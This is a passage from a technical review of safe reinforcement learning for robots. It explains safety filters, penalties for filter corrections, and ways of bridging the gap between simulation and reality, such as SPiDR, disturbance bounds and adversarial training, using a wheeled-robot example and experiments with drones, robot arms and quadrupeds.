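for some positive number λ. The closest permitted action lies exactly on the limit. Substituting it into the model gives b + gᵀp − λgᵀg = C, and therefore

λ = (b + gᵀp − C) / (gᵀg)

If this is negative, the proposal was already within the limit and the layer leaves it unchanged. The formula corrects for only one limit, so Dalal and colleagues assume that no proposal needs correcting for two limits at once.

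For the wheeled robot, the signal could be the total space that an action requires, with a limit of 0.75 m. For small accelerations, this total is about 0.7 + 0.055a. The prediction for 2 m/s² is 0.81 m, 0.06 m over the limit, so the layer lowers the acceleration by 0.06/0.055 = 1.09 m/s², to 0.91 m/s². The true limit is 0.89 m/s². The linear model leaves out a small squared term, so the robot would need about a millimetre more space than it has.

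Dalal and colleagues also assume that the signal stays the same when the command is zero, since they set b to its present value. This suits a robot that stands still when commanded to move at zero speed, but the wheeled robot coasts on a zero command and keeps approaching the wall. The researchers fitted g to logged steps in which the system took random actions, so the model may be wrong in states that rarely appear in the log.

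Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) point out in *Safety Filtering While Training* that such a layer is designed to prevent violations only at the next step. If the signal were just the distance to the wall, the layer would let the wheeled robot accelerate at 2 m/s². When they tried the method on their own drone tasks, training did not converge.

### Adding a filter after training

A policy trained without a filter has learned what happens when the robot carries out its commands. Once a filter changes some of those commands, what it learned is partly wrong, even if the simulator was perfect.

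Suppose the wheeled robot's policy always proposes 2 m/s² and the filter replaces every rejected action with full braking. Starting 0.75 m from the wall at 2 m/s, the robot brakes for two steps, after which it is slow enough for the filter to accept the proposal, and it accelerates for one step. It then brakes for three steps, accelerates for one, brakes for one and stops 1 cm from the wall. The robot stays safe, but it switches repeatedly between full braking and full acceleration in less than a second, which Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues call chattering. Projection would stop the robot more smoothly here, with one step of gentle acceleration followed by continuous braking.

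A filter can also make a robot stall. If a policy without memory always drives straight towards its goal and a post is in the way, the filter stops the robot in front of the post. The observation then stays the same, so the policy keeps outputting the same motion and the filter keeps rejecting it. The filter in *Agile But Safe* left the robot stuck in many runs.

Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025) add in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that unrestricted training may produce a policy that relies on unsafe states or actions. Such a policy has not learned a safe alternative, so it may fail altogether once a filter blocks its usual behaviour.

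### Training with the filter in place

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested three changes to training. First, the filter corrects the policy's actions in the simulator, so the policy learns what happens after a correction. Second, the reward includes a penalty of α‖p − a‖², where p is the proposed action, a is the corrected one and α scales the penalty. Third, every run starts from a state from which the filter can find a safe plan.

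The task was to fly a simulated Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor, along a figure-eight. The permitted area was 5 per cent smaller than the figure, so a drone that followed the path exactly would have left the area. The researchers trained each kind of policy five times and tested all of them with a predictive safety filter. The comparison policies had trained without the filter, some with a fixed penalty for breaking a limit.

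With all three changes, the policies scored up to 7.3 per cent higher than policies trained with no changes and no penalty. A measure of how fast the commands varied fell by up to 75 per cent, which indicates much less chattering. However, the policies scored only 2 per cent higher than those trained with the best fixed penalty. During training, the filtered policies broke a limit in 0.22 per cent of steps, compared with 82.8 per cent for the unpenalised ones. The rate was not zero because the filter could exceed the limits slightly, with a penalty, so that it could always find a plan.

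Policies trained with the filter needed 2.5 times fewer steps to reach a score of 200 out of 250, but each step took about five times as long because the filter had to solve an optimisation problem. The total computing time to reach that score therefore roughly doubled. On a real robot, needing fewer trials would matter more than the extra computing time.

The researchers also trained policies with domain randomization and flew each one five times on a real Crazyflie drone. Training with the filter raised the score by up to 20 per cent over unpenalised training and reduced the variation in commands by up to 35 per cent. Compared with a fixed penalty, it raised the score by at most 1.5 per cent and the commands varied 7 per cent more, so the fixed penalty gave most of the benefit on the real drone. The filter's guarantee did not strictly cover these flights, because the researchers treated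 the largest model errors as outliers and set the filter's error bound at less than half the worst error they had measured.

### Avoiding emergency stops

Thumm and colleagues wanted to reduce the emergency stops caused by the kind of check that Thumm and Althoff had developed for robot arms near people. That check approves only a short stretch of movement at a time, so it may let a movement begin and then stop the robot halfway.

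Their two new methods check the whole movement, followed by a stop, before it begins. If this check fails, proactive replacement draws random actions until one passes or it reaches a set number of attempts. Proactive projection instead chooses a point on the straight line from the robot's current position to the intended one. It takes the furthest point the robot can reach without entering space an obstacle could occupy, and moves that point closer to the robot if the movement still fails the check. If either method finds no acceptable movement, the robot takes a neutral action, such as not moving, and the original check continues to protect it.

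In simulated driving tasks, over ten training runs, projection greatly reduced the number of emergency stops and slightly lowered the reward. Replacement was less effective because the random draws often failed to produce an acceptable action. When a simulated six-jointed arm reached for targets near a moving person, both methods reduced emergency stops tenfold. This time replacement did not reduce performance, while projection reduced it slightly. Random draws probably succeed more often near one person than among many obstacles. The researchers also ran the policies on a real arm and report smoother motion and fewer stops, but they show this only in a video and give no counts.

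They also tried subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward each time an emergency stop occurred. A penalty of 0.01 had no effect, while a penalty of 0.1 led to a policy that avoided emergency stops above all else and performed badly. The penalty in the Crazyflie experiments grew with the size of the correction, which may have made it easier to tune, since small corrections were penalized only slightly.

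In one of the driving tasks, the robot had to drive to the correct button, and a permitted button could become forbidden the moment the robot touched it, so standing still was not always safe. The check couldn't handle this hazard, so Thumm and colleagues left the buttons out of it. A cost limit on wrong presses reduced them significantly but did not rule them out.

### When filtering costs no performance

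Restricting a policy might seem bound to lower the best performance it can reach. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that it doesn't if the filter is perfect. They treat the filter as part of the environment, so the policy can propose any action p in state x, and the robot executes φ(x, p), the filter's output. A perfect filter meets two conditions in every recoverable state:

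- φ(x, p) is in the safe action set S(x) for every proposal p.
- φ(x, p) = p whenever p is already in S(x).

With a perfect filter, the best reward any policy can earn equals the best reward of a safe policy, meaning one that chooses only safe actions. It is at least as high because the filter never changes a safe policy's actions, so the best safe policy earns the same reward with the filter as without it. It can't be higher because the robot executes only safe actions whatever the policy proposes, so any policy combined with the filter is itself a safe policy.

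The theorem also requires every training run to start in a recoverable state, the rewards to be bounded, and the environment and the filter to stay the same over time. The robot must keep the filter after training. If the learning algorithm would normally converge, it still converges with the filter, but the theorem gives no limit on how long this takes. The theorem compares the learned policy only with the best safe policy, and an unsafe policy might get a higher reward.

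Real filters often fail the second condition. For example, the barrier function with α = 5 ruled out coasting at 0.75 m from the wall, although coasting was safe. If coasting is the best action there, the robot can't take it, however long the policy trains with that filter.

Oh and colleagues could not build a perfect filter for their experiments, so they used two learned ones. One used a safety critic to evaluate each action, while the other simulated the action followed by a learned fallback policy. The researchers trained a simulated car on two separate tasks, reaching a goal among pillars and driving quickly around a circle inside a walled square, with five training runs for each method.

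The filter that simulated the fallback prevented every violation. The filter that relied on the critic alone let some through, but fewer than occurred with either unfiltered training method. Policies trained with either filter matched or exceeded the final rewards of the unfiltered methods. In the circle task, the policy trained with the simulating filter also learned faster and earned more reward than the others.

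These results agree with the theorem but do not test it directly, because neither filter is known to allow every safe action and the best possible reward is unknown. They better support the claim that an imperfect filter can be good enough for simple tasks.

### Robots that compete

An opponent that looks for a robot's weaknesses makes the problem harder, because the environment no longer stays the same. *Turning Safety into Competence* extends the theorem to two players with perfect filters. If neither player can gain by changing its strategy in the filtered game, neither can gain by switching to another safe strategy in the original game. The result does not cover opponents that are willing to act unsafely.

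The researchers tested the idea with simulated Unitree Go2 quadrupeds. In one game, an attacker had to reach a line before time ran out while a defender tried to stop it. A robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. They compared a policy trained with a learned filter to four policies trained without one, then gave those four the same filter for the matches.

| Training method | Games won without a filter | Games won with the filter | Games without a violation, no filter | Games without a violation, with the filter |
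|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter present during training | – | 77.5% | – | 87.9% |
| Run ends after a violation | 68.1% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 51.4% | 41.6% | 68.9% | 76.6% |
| Cost limit, adaptive penalty | 63.0% | 49.5% | 67.6% | 75.7% |
| Cost limit, constrained updates | 22.3% | 30.6% | 46.9% | 71.4% |

Adding the filter after training reduced wins for three of the four policies. The researchers explain that such policies keep proposing unsafe actions in some states, so the filter often interrupts them. In a second game, where both robots raced to reach each other's line, adding the filter changed win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points, but the policy trained with the filter still won far more often. Its learned filter was imperfect, and even this policy had a violation in about one in eight attack-and-defence games.

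On a real field, a Go2 trained with the filter played ten rounds in each role against a person. It scored in seven rounds as attacker and held the person off in seven as defender, with three safety violations in all. The best of the other policies scored five times and held the person off six times, with six violations. But the other policies ran without a filter in these trials, so the results don't separate the benefit of training with a filter from the benefit of using one during play.

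### Gradients through the filter

Reinforcement learning usually has to estimate from many trials how a change in the policy would affect its reward. A differentiable simulator can calculate this directly, because it supplies the derivative of the reward with respect to each action. Walter and colleagues include the filter in this calculation. For a single step and a single command, the chain rule gives

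dr/dp = (dr/da)(da/dp)

where r is the reward, p is the proposed action and a is the one that the robot executes.

With projection, the last factor can be zero. At 0.75 m from the wall, proposals of 2 and 1.9 m/s² both become 0.89 m/s², so a small change in the proposal doesn't change the reward. The calculation then gives no reason to lower the proposal, even if gentle braking would earn much more, and training can get stuck.

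A ray mask avoids this by moving actions towards the centre of the safe action set. For the wheeled robot, the set runs from −4 to 0.89 m/s², so its centre is −1.55. The linear version scales commands between −1.55 and 2 into the range from −1.55 to 0.89, which also changes commands that were already safe. Walter and colleagues therefore propose a hyperbolic version that changes most safe commands less.

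| Proposed (m/s²) | Projection | Linear ray mask | Hyperbolic ray mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 1.9 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.48 | −0.02 |
| −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |

The filters were tested on three simulated tasks, with ten training runs each. On the pendulum-balancing task, which takes only one command, two runs with projection failed to learn, compared with one run without a filter and none with the linear ray mask. On the quadrotor-balancing task, both filters led to worse policies than unfiltered training. On the task of managing a household's battery and heat pump, the ray mask greatly improved the result.

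Adding a penalty on the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions restored the missing gradient. With the penalty, projection performed as well as unfiltered training, although a few runs still got stuck. The same penalty reduced corrections in the Crazyflie experiments. The filters also slowed training. On the pendulum, the gradient-based algorithm took about five times as long with projection and ten times as long with the ray mask.

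### Keeping a diffusion policy on its path

Some policies learn from recorded demonstrations instead of trial and error, so they get no practice with a filter. A diffusion policy, for example, starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a short sequence of movements like those in the demonstrations. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, note that the many existing demonstrations were recorded without such filters. If a filter pushes the arm aside to avoid someone, the arm may end up in a position that no demonstration contains, and the policy may fail to continue correctly from there.

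The PACS method changes only how fast the arm moves along its intended path. It joins a sequence of planned positions into one smooth trajectory, then applies the same kind of check as Thumm and Althoff's method up to 1,000 times a second. If the check fails, the arm brakes along the path. The policy's observations contain camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so slowing down does not by itself create an unfamiliar observation.

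Römer and colleagues compared PACS with a control barrier function on a real Franka arm that sorted blocks while a person took some of them away. Over 30 runs with each filter, the arm succeeded in 80 per cent with PACS and 43 per cent with the barrier function, which often pushed it away from the demonstrated positions. In three simulated tasks with a moving obstacle, the average success rate was 69 per cent with PACS and 4 per cent with the barrier function. PACS reached 70 per cent with its braking switched off, so braking barely reduced the success rate. A standard controller without a filter reached 91 per cent, and they attribute much of this difference to small errors in converting hand positions into joint angles.

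The tests on the real arm also included handing over a block and feeding someone with a fork. These tasks require contact, so the filter limited impact energy instead of forbidding contact. Across all the real tasks, the success rate was 80 per cent with PACS and 79 per cent without. The unfiltered policies violated the safety limits in 56 per cent of time steps and the filtered ones never did. The measured feeding runs used a printed face with a hole for the mouth, and a real person took part only in a demonstration.

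An arm that can only slow down along its path can't go around obstacles. If someone puts a box on the path, the arm will wait in front of it. Römer and colleagues leave such obstacles to future work. The method also needs a robot that is safe when it stops, which excludes a humanoid in the middle of a step.

### Dependence on the filter

A policy that trains behind a filter may never learn to avoid danger by itself. For example, suppose the wheeled robot gets more reward the sooner it reaches the wall, and its filter uses projection. If the policy always proposes 2 m/s², the robot accelerates for as long as it safely can, and the filter then makes it brake just in time. This policy is optimal under the theorem's definition, because only the executed actions count. But if the filter fails for a single step at the wrong moment, the robot will hit the wall.

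Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues acknowledge that policies can become dependent on the filter, but argue that this is not a problem if the filter stays on. This is a good argument about performance but a weaker one about safety, because a check can finish late or miss an obstacle, and a policy that brakes by itself would then provide some protection.

Training without a filter does not necessarily produce a policy that stays within the limits on its own. With the filter switched off in simulation, every kind of policy broke the limits, including those trained without it. Policies trained with larger penalties, either for corrections by the filter or for violations, broke them less often.

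Penalising corrections is therefore a reasonable compromise. A wheeled-robot policy that proposes full braking at the right moment produces the same motion as one that leaves the braking to the filter, but avoids the penalty. The penalty must not be too large, though. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tried four values of α from 0.1 to 100, and α = 1 scored best. They also warn that the trained policy is not guaranteed to always propose safe actions.

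The penalty doesn't help with states that the policy has never visited. If the filter corrects every action and every run starts in a safe state, the policy gets no practice outside the filter's safe set. A strong shove could push a real robot out of that set into a state it could still recover from, but the policy might respond badly. Some extra training in simulation with the filter off could provide this practice.

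## When the real robot moves differently from the simulator

The wheeled robot's filter lets it coast at 0.75 m from the wall because its model uses a braking deceleration of 4 m/s². On the dusty floor, the brakes achieve only 2.5 m/s². After coasting for 0.1 s, the robot is 0.55 m from the wall and still moving at 2 m/s. Even with full braking from there, it hits the wall at √(2² − 2 × 2.5 × 0.55) ≈ 1.1 m/s. If the brakes also act 0.1 s late, the robot travels another 0.2 m before slowing down and hits the wall at 1.5 m/s.

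In this example, the safety argument fails because its third premise, that the model covers the real motion, is false. The range sensor is exact, the check finishes on time and the failure set includes the collision. The coasting step goes exactly as predicted, so the error first appears after 0.1 s of full braking, when the sensors show a speed of 1.75 m/s instead of 1.6 m/s. By then the robot is 0.36 m from the wall and would need 0.38 m to stop even with the brakes that the model assumes, so the safe action set is already empty.

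A collision was already unavoidable before the robot coasted. Stopping from 2 m/s on the dusty floor takes 0.8 m, so full braking from 0.75 m away would still have ended in a collision, though only at 0.5 m/s. The model had wrongly classified this state as recoverable.

### Building the set for a range of floors and delays

A designer who suspects such errors can build the set for a range of conditions W, which engineers call a disturbance bound. For the wheeled robot, W could include every braking strength from 2.5 to 4 m/s² and every delay up to 0.1 s. An action is then safe only if the robot can stop in time under the worst combination of the two.

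| Errors that the set allows for | Distance needed to coast for one step at 2 m/s and then stop |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7 m |
| Brakes act 0.1 s late | 0.9 m |
| Braking as weak as 2.5 m/s² | 1.0 m |
| Both | 1.2 m |

With both errors in the set, the filter would have rejected coasting at any distance below 1.2 m, and the robot would have stopped in time on either floor. The filter would also restrict the robot more on the clean floor. The highest speed from which the robot is guaranteed to stop within 0.75 m falls from about 2.4 m/s to 1.7 m/s, although on the clean floor it could stop in that distance from the higher speed.

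A wider bound covers more floors but restricts the robot more. If the designer also allowed for a wet patch where the robot could brake at only 0.5 m/s², it would need 4.4 m to coast for one step and stop from 2 m/s, so it could never drive towards a wall at that speed in a room 4 m long. The designer therefore has to base the bound on evidence about the floors the robot will meet.

The bound can vary with the robot's state and action. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) calculates a gap γ(x, u) for state x and action u. This gap limits how far the average next state in a noisy model of the system can be from the next state in a simpler model. It could be almost zero while the wheeled robot coasts and large when the robot brakes hard.

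A bound on the gap estimated from samples holds only with a chosen probability, and the chances of error add up over the quantities in the state. If each bound has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the guarantee is 98 per cent for the wheeled robot's distance and speed together, but only 86 per cent for the 14 angles and speeds of a seven-joint arm. The gap is also measured for the average next state, so a filter would need a further allowance for noise in single steps.

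### SPiDR's bound on the real cost

Calculating a worst case for every action is impractical for many robots trained in simulation. SPiDR, which As and colleagues tested on hardware (see the first section), builds caution into training instead. It keeps domain randomization and a cost limit but adds a cost for actions whose results are uncertain. This narrows the choice of policies before deployment, but no filter checks individual actions on the robot.

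The method starts from a bound on the real cost of a policy π:

C_real(π) ≤ C_sim(π) + (γL / (1 − γ)) × D(π)

C_sim(π) is the expected discounted cost, averaged over the randomized simulators. D(π) is the average discrepancy between the simulated and the real next state, over the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation. To measure this discrepancy, As and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the simulated next states would have to move to match the real ones. L is the most that the expected future cost can change when the state changes by one unit.

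The proof compares a simulated run with a real one by replacing simulated steps with real ones. Each replacement shifts the next state, and the later cost changes by at most L times the distance of that shift. The factor γ/(1 − γ) converts the average discrepancy per step into a discounted total for the whole run. When γ = 0.99, this factor is 99, so even a small average discrepancy can matter.

As and colleagues also construct an example in which tiny simulator errors make domain randomization unsafe. A policy chooses between two actions, either of which may lead to a state that brings both reward and cost. In one version, the riskier action has a 51 per cent chance of leading there in every simulator, and the other has a 50 per cent chance. The real chances are each one percentage point higher, at 52 and 51 per cent. If the cost limit allows a chance of up to 51 per cent, training selects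 the riskier action for its reward, and the policy exceeds the limit in reality.

The bound requires L to be finite, which depends on how the designer defines the cost. If a collision has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, a millimetre's difference in position can change the wheeled robot's future cost from 0 to 1, and no finite L exists unless randomness in the motion smooths out the jump. A cost that grows with the energy of the impact avoids the jump, because the lightest touch has a cost of almost 0. As and colleagues used such a cost for collisions in their race-car experiment, although their reason was to penalise hard impacts more than soft ones.

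### Replacing the unknown discrepancy with disagreement

Nobody can calculate D(π) before the robot has run, because it involves the real motion. SPiDR substitutes the disagreement among simulators. From the same state and action, n randomized simulators each predict a next state, and the method adds up the variances of all the quantities in it:

v(s, a) = Var(first quantity) + Var(second quantity) + …

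Training then uses the cost c(s, a) + λv(s, a), where the designer chooses λ. The algorithm changes only how the simulator collects experience:

1. Draw many simulators at random to run the policy in parallel, and for each of them draw n more for comparison.
2. At each step, let the policy choose an action and let the main simulator calculate the next state, the reward and the cost.
3. Give the same state and action to the n comparison simulators, and calculate the variance of their predictions.
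4. Add λ times this variance to the cost, and continue from the main simulator's next state.
5. Pass the recorded runs to any reinforcement learning algorithm that can respect a cost limit.

Of the ten simulators from the first section, nine have a clean floor and one has a dusty floor. If the wheeled robot brakes fully from 2 m/s for one step, its predicted speed is 1.6 m/s on the clean floor and 1.75 m/s on the dusty one. The variance across the ten simulators is about 0.002, so with λ = 500 each step of full braking adds about 1 to the cost. The policy that braked fully from 0.6 m had an expected cost of exactly 0.1, which met the limit. Its five braking steps now raise the total to about 5, so it no longer meets the limit.

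Braking at 2.5 m/s² adds no penalty, because all ten simulators can carry out that command and predict the same result. The penalty therefore trains the policy to brake this gently instead of relying on harder braking that the robot may not be capable of. The robot then has to start braking at least 0.8 m from the wall, and it stops in time on both floors.

### The race car and the quadruped

As and colleagues tested SPiDR's policies in five trials on the race car and ten on the Go1 quadruped. Policies trained with domain randomization had exceeded the cost limit in the same trials. Each method was trained with five random seeds. The car had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles or leaving its arena, and a motion-capture system measured its position. SPiDR stayed within the cost limit on the real car. It also did better at the task than domain randomization, whose policies often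 drove too fast and overshot the goal.

The Go1 had to follow commands to walk and turn. SPiDR again met the limit, and both methods lost a similar amount of task performance in the move from simulation. The result was the same with a different learning algorithm. The cost was 1 whenever any joint went beyond 75 per cent of its limit and 0 otherwise, so it did not count falls themselves. Excessive joint motion can make the legs hit each other, which can cause a fall or serious damage. The researchers chose this cost because the robot measures its joint angles reliably.

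The comparison on the Go1 also included RAMU, an earlier method that trains with pessimistic estimates to allow for model errors. RAMU's policies followed the commands in about 12 per cent of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR's completed every trial without falling. But RAMU had trained in a single simulator, without randomization, so the result is weaker evidence against pessimistic estimates than it seems. As and colleagues suspect that the lack of randomization caused most of the failures, and they suggest combining the two methods.

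A simpler alternative is to train with a stricter cost limit than the real one. On the race car, this reduced the real cost but did not bring it within the limit, even when the researchers set the limit in simulation to zero. The learning algorithm could not find a policy that met it. A stricter limit also adds the same extra caution in every state, including those where the simulator is accurate.

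In tests on three simulated walking and running tasks, every ensemble of eight or more comparison simulators kept the cost within the limit, and larger ensembles hardly changed the reward. Training with up to 32 simulators took only slightly longer than ordinary domain randomization. With one simulator (n = 1), there is nothing to compare, so the penalty disappears, leaving only domain randomization.

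Choosing λ is harder, because the right value depends on how much the real robot differs from the simulator. As and colleagues choose a range in which the penalty is about as large as the ordinary cost. They then test the policy trained with the largest value on the real robot, and reduce λ until the measured cost is close to the limit. They argue that this keeps the robot safe from the first trial if the initial λ is large enough, and that later trials only improve performance. But the designer needs prior knowledge of the simulator's accuracy to judge what is large enough.

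### When every simulator leaves out the same effect

Suppose the designer of the wheeled robot never thought of dust, so all ten simulators brake at 4 m/s². They may differ in other ways, but full braking from 2 m/s leads to 1.6 m/s in all of them, so the variance is zero and the penalty vanishes. Training can again select a policy that starts braking half a metre from the wall, and on the dusty floor that policy hits the wall at 1.2 m/s. A delay missing from every simulator would also go unnoticed.

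The proof in SPiDR, by As and colleagues, assumes that the real robot's motion is close to the mixture of all the randomized simulators, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The divergence is infinite if the real robot can move in a way that has zero probability under the mixture. For a braking step on a dusty floor, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3, if one of ten simulators has a dusty floor. If none of them does, the divergence is infinite and the proof does not apply.

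They also assume that the simulators' predictions always differ by some minimum amount on average. The proof needs this because the bound on real cost contains a distance, while the penalty contains a squared distance, which is far smaller when the distance is small. If the average distance is at least m, it is no larger than its square divided by m, so a sufficiently large λ can make the penalty at least as large as the distance term in the bound. The required λ grows without limit as m approaches zero.

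As and colleagues consider the minimum spread a mild assumption because many real systems have noise in their motion and sensors. But noise can create spread without representing the missing effect. If the designer added the same random noise to all ten clean-floor simulators, the penalty would be equally large for gentle and hard braking. It would then act like a stricter cost limit and would not favor gentle braking.

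Even under these assumptions, the discrepancy is bounded only by a multiple of v plus a term for the remaining mismatch between the simulators and reality. Adding more simulators doesn't shrink that term. The designer has to choose λ so that the penalty covers this term too, which is impossible wherever v is zero.

In practice, disagreement between simulated models over one effect can warn of problems from another effect that training left out or held fixed. As and colleagues tested this in simulation. They trained race car policies in models without tyre forces, then included those forces in the test, where SPiDR was the only method that met the cost limit. Widening the range of a throttle setting did not make ordinary domain randomization safe on the race car. For a quadruped, they varied the strength of some motors during training but kept the friction fixed, then reduced the friction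 in the test. SPiDR met the limit there too.

A likely reason is that some states are sensitive to almost any error. When As and colleagues mapped the disagreement for a pole balanced on a cart, it generally increased with the force of the action. Whenever the cart was being pushed, the disagreement peaked with the pole near upright, where a small error grows quickly. Avoiding such states because one parameter is uncertain also protects against errors in other parameters. In all six simulated tasks, the penalty was at least as large as the actual increase in cost between training and test, although the margin for the humanoid was close to zero.

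The wheeled robot shows why this is unreliable. If its simulators varied only the strength of acceleration, the penalty would discourage the robot from speeding up. That might shorten its stops by accident, but the penalty wouldn't make a robot already moving at 2 m/s brake earlier.

### Disturbing the actions during training

Training can also prepare a policy for effects that nobody has modelled by disturbing its actions. Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, mix each action with random noise or with the action of an adversary that tries to increase the cost:

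executed action = (1 − α) × policy's action + α × adversary's action

Suppose the adversary always accelerates the wheeled robot at 2 m/s² and α is 0.25. Full braking then produces an acceleration of 0.75 × (−4) + 0.25 × 2 = −2.5 m/s², the same as on the dusty floor. The policy therefore learns to leave enough room to stop there without training in a simulator that models dust.

Some errors are harder to imitate in this way. A delay of 0.1 s removes the whole first step of braking, which the adversary can do only if α is at least 2/3. But the adversary acts at every step, so with α = 2/3 the robot could never slow down, and the only safe policy would be never to start moving.

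Zubia and colleagues prove that if the possible real dynamics differ from the simulator's by a limited amount, there is some number δ such that a policy that is safe under every change of the simulator up to δ is also safe on the real system. The proof takes δ to be the largest difference between the simulator and any of the possible real systems. Because a designer may not know this difference, and the link between α and δ is known only in special cases, the researchers chose α by experiment.

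Their theorem also requires a way to translate real states into simulated ones without losing information that affects the cost. This is hard to satisfy if, for example, the simulator has no variable for the floor's grip. The requirement can fail even when the policy is robust to every disturbance included in training.

The robust policy serves as a guide for a second policy, the student, which learns the actual task in the new environment. A bonus for movement keeps the guide from learning to do nothing, which would often be safe but would teach the student little. The student controls the robot until a cost occurs, and then the guide takes over for the rest of the run. Guides trained with disturbances tended to have lower worst-case costs, and some let the student learn without exceeding the cost limit. Waiting for the first cost suits harms that build up gradually, but the wheeled robot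 would already have hit the wall by the time the guide took over.

### Measuring the real robot's parameters

A robot that could identify its floor would not need to prepare for every possible floor. The wheeled robot could test its brakes by braking fully for one step while it was still 10 m from the wall. If its speed fell from 2 to 1.6 m/s, it could use the shorter stopping distance. If its speed fell only to 1.75 m/s, it would have to use the longer one. If it did not brake hard until it neared the wall, it would detect the dust too late.

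Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, train a network to do this identification. It turns recorded steps into a short list of numbers that describes the environment, and the policy receives this list along with the state. After N real steps, the expected cost satisfies

real cost ≤ d + L × ε(N)

where d is the cost limit, ε(N) is the expected error in the description of the environment, and L is the largest effect of one unit of that error on the cost. The term that SPiDR has to estimate from disagreement therefore shrinks as the robot collects experience.

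The robot has to act before it has collected any data, so Han and Feng make the policy more cautious at first. The policy initially considers only the upper part of the predicted distribution of costs, then includes more of the lower costs as the estimate improves. If this caution reduces the expected cost by at least L × ε(N), the policy stays within the limit. They prove that some degree of caution is enough once the robot has collected a minimum number of steps, so the earlier steps have no guarantee.

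The experiments tested the method on a navigation task with hazards and on a driving task in which one car follows another. The policies trained in 2,048 simulated environments. Deployment was also simulated, in 64 new environments with parameters outside the training range.

| Training method | Navigation: cost (limit 10) | Navigation: reward | Driving: cost (limit 20) | Driving: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
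| Han and Feng's method | 8.9 | 49.6 | 16.8 | 364.9 |
| SPiDR | 11.2 | 43.4 | 18.5 | 279.9 |
| Domain randomization | 35.9 | 83.2 | 21.6 | 405.3 |
| Adversarial changes to observations | 24.1 | 12.9 | 27.8 | 366.0 |
| One simulator | 29.6 | 91.4 | 31.0 | 284.4 |

Their method met both limits and earned more reward than SPiDR, which slightly exceeded the limit in navigation. When they removed the initial caution, the robot exceeded the navigation limit at first and met it only as it gathered experience. Most of the early safety therefore came from caution, as it does with a disturbance bound.

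Identification does not solve the problem of effects missing from the simulators. Han and Feng assume that the real environment falls within the randomized distribution, and they use simulations to calculate how much caution a given number of steps requires. If no simulator included dust, the network would not have been trained to recognise it, and the calculated caution could be too low. The tests outside the training range suggest some tolerance, but they changed simulator parameters rather than using a real robot.

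The method also assumes that the environment stays the same. If the wheeled robot tests its brakes on a clean floor and then drives onto dust, its braking estimate will be wrong when it needs to stop. Han and Feng leave such changes, such as a dry road turning icy, to future work. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, seek a guarantee that doesn't depend on the simulator's quality, so their work is relevant to the tests used to decide whether to deploy a policy.

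### A quadrotor in a second simulator

Testing a policy in a second, more detailed simulator directly measures how large a margin it needs. In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026) trained a quadrotor to fly at up to 1 m/s among four cylinders with a radius of 0.7 m. The policy received the cylinders' exact positions, so perception errors could not explain a collision.

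Their constraint focuses on the worst moments of a flight. A brief collision can add little to the total cost of a long flight, so they use a smooth approximation of the highest cost at any step. This approximation separated flights with and without a collision almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998, compared with 0.697 for the total. The constraint applies during training and does not check actions in flight.

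In the training simulator, the policy reached its goal in all 10,240 test flights and collided in 0.44 per cent of them. In 5 per cent of flights, the drone came within 18 mm of an obstacle. For a policy trained with a fixed collision penalty, the equivalent distance was 665 mm. That policy never collided, but it scored worse on speed control and smoothness.

Tan and colleagues then moved the policy unchanged to Gazebo, a simulator with more detailed dynamics, together with the PX4 flight controller. Across 100 flights, the deepest incursion into an obstacle rose from an average of 0.1 mm to 18.8 mm, and the worst reached 97.1 mm. The error in following the commanded velocity rose by only 13 per cent, so a test of flight performance alone would have missed much of the change in safety. The researchers think that noise and the flight controller's different response caused the change.

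A real quadrotor flew about ten of the same test cases without an incursion. On a separate course of 12 legs around four obstacles, it entered an obstacle's boundary on one leg, by up to 8 cm. The boundaries were virtual cylinders represented by physical objects, so an incursion did not necessarily mean an impact. But the researchers measured clearance from the drone's centre of mass, so a positive clearance alone doesn't show that the propellers missed the obstacle.

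Tan and colleagues suggest enlarging the obstacles during training by a margin that matches the observed incursions. This margin is a disturbance bound expressed as a distance. Adding 97 mm around every obstacle would narrow the tightest passage on the real course from 1.01 m to about 0.82 m, which may be acceptable. However, the deepest incursion in 100 flights is not an upper limit, because another flight under the same conditions has about a 1 in 101 chance of going deeper.

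Conditions may also become harder. When the researchers doubled the number of obstacles and allowed gaps as narrow as 0.5 m, one flight in twenty went at least 19 cm into an obstacle, even in the simulator used for training. Adding a 19 cm margin on both sides would reduce a 0.5 m gap to 12 cm, so the drone would have to find another way round or, if there was none, stay where it was.

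## Hazards that the set was never built to exclude

Tan and colleagues suggest a margin that enlarges obstacles whose exact positions the quadrotor's policy receives. The margin does not protect against an obstacle that the robot's sensors miss. The safety argument also assumes that the measured state is accurate enough and that the failure set includes every harm that matters. Either assumption can be false even if the robot moves exactly as the simulator predicts. A robot can also encounter a situation that nobody thought to include in training.

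### A glass door, a mug of tea and a hoist

Suppose the wheeled robot is driving at 2 m/s down a corridor with a closed glass door 0.75 m ahead and a wall 5 m ahead. Its range sensor uses light, which passes through the glass, so it reports 5 m of open space. The filter then permits any acceleration, and the robot hits the door.

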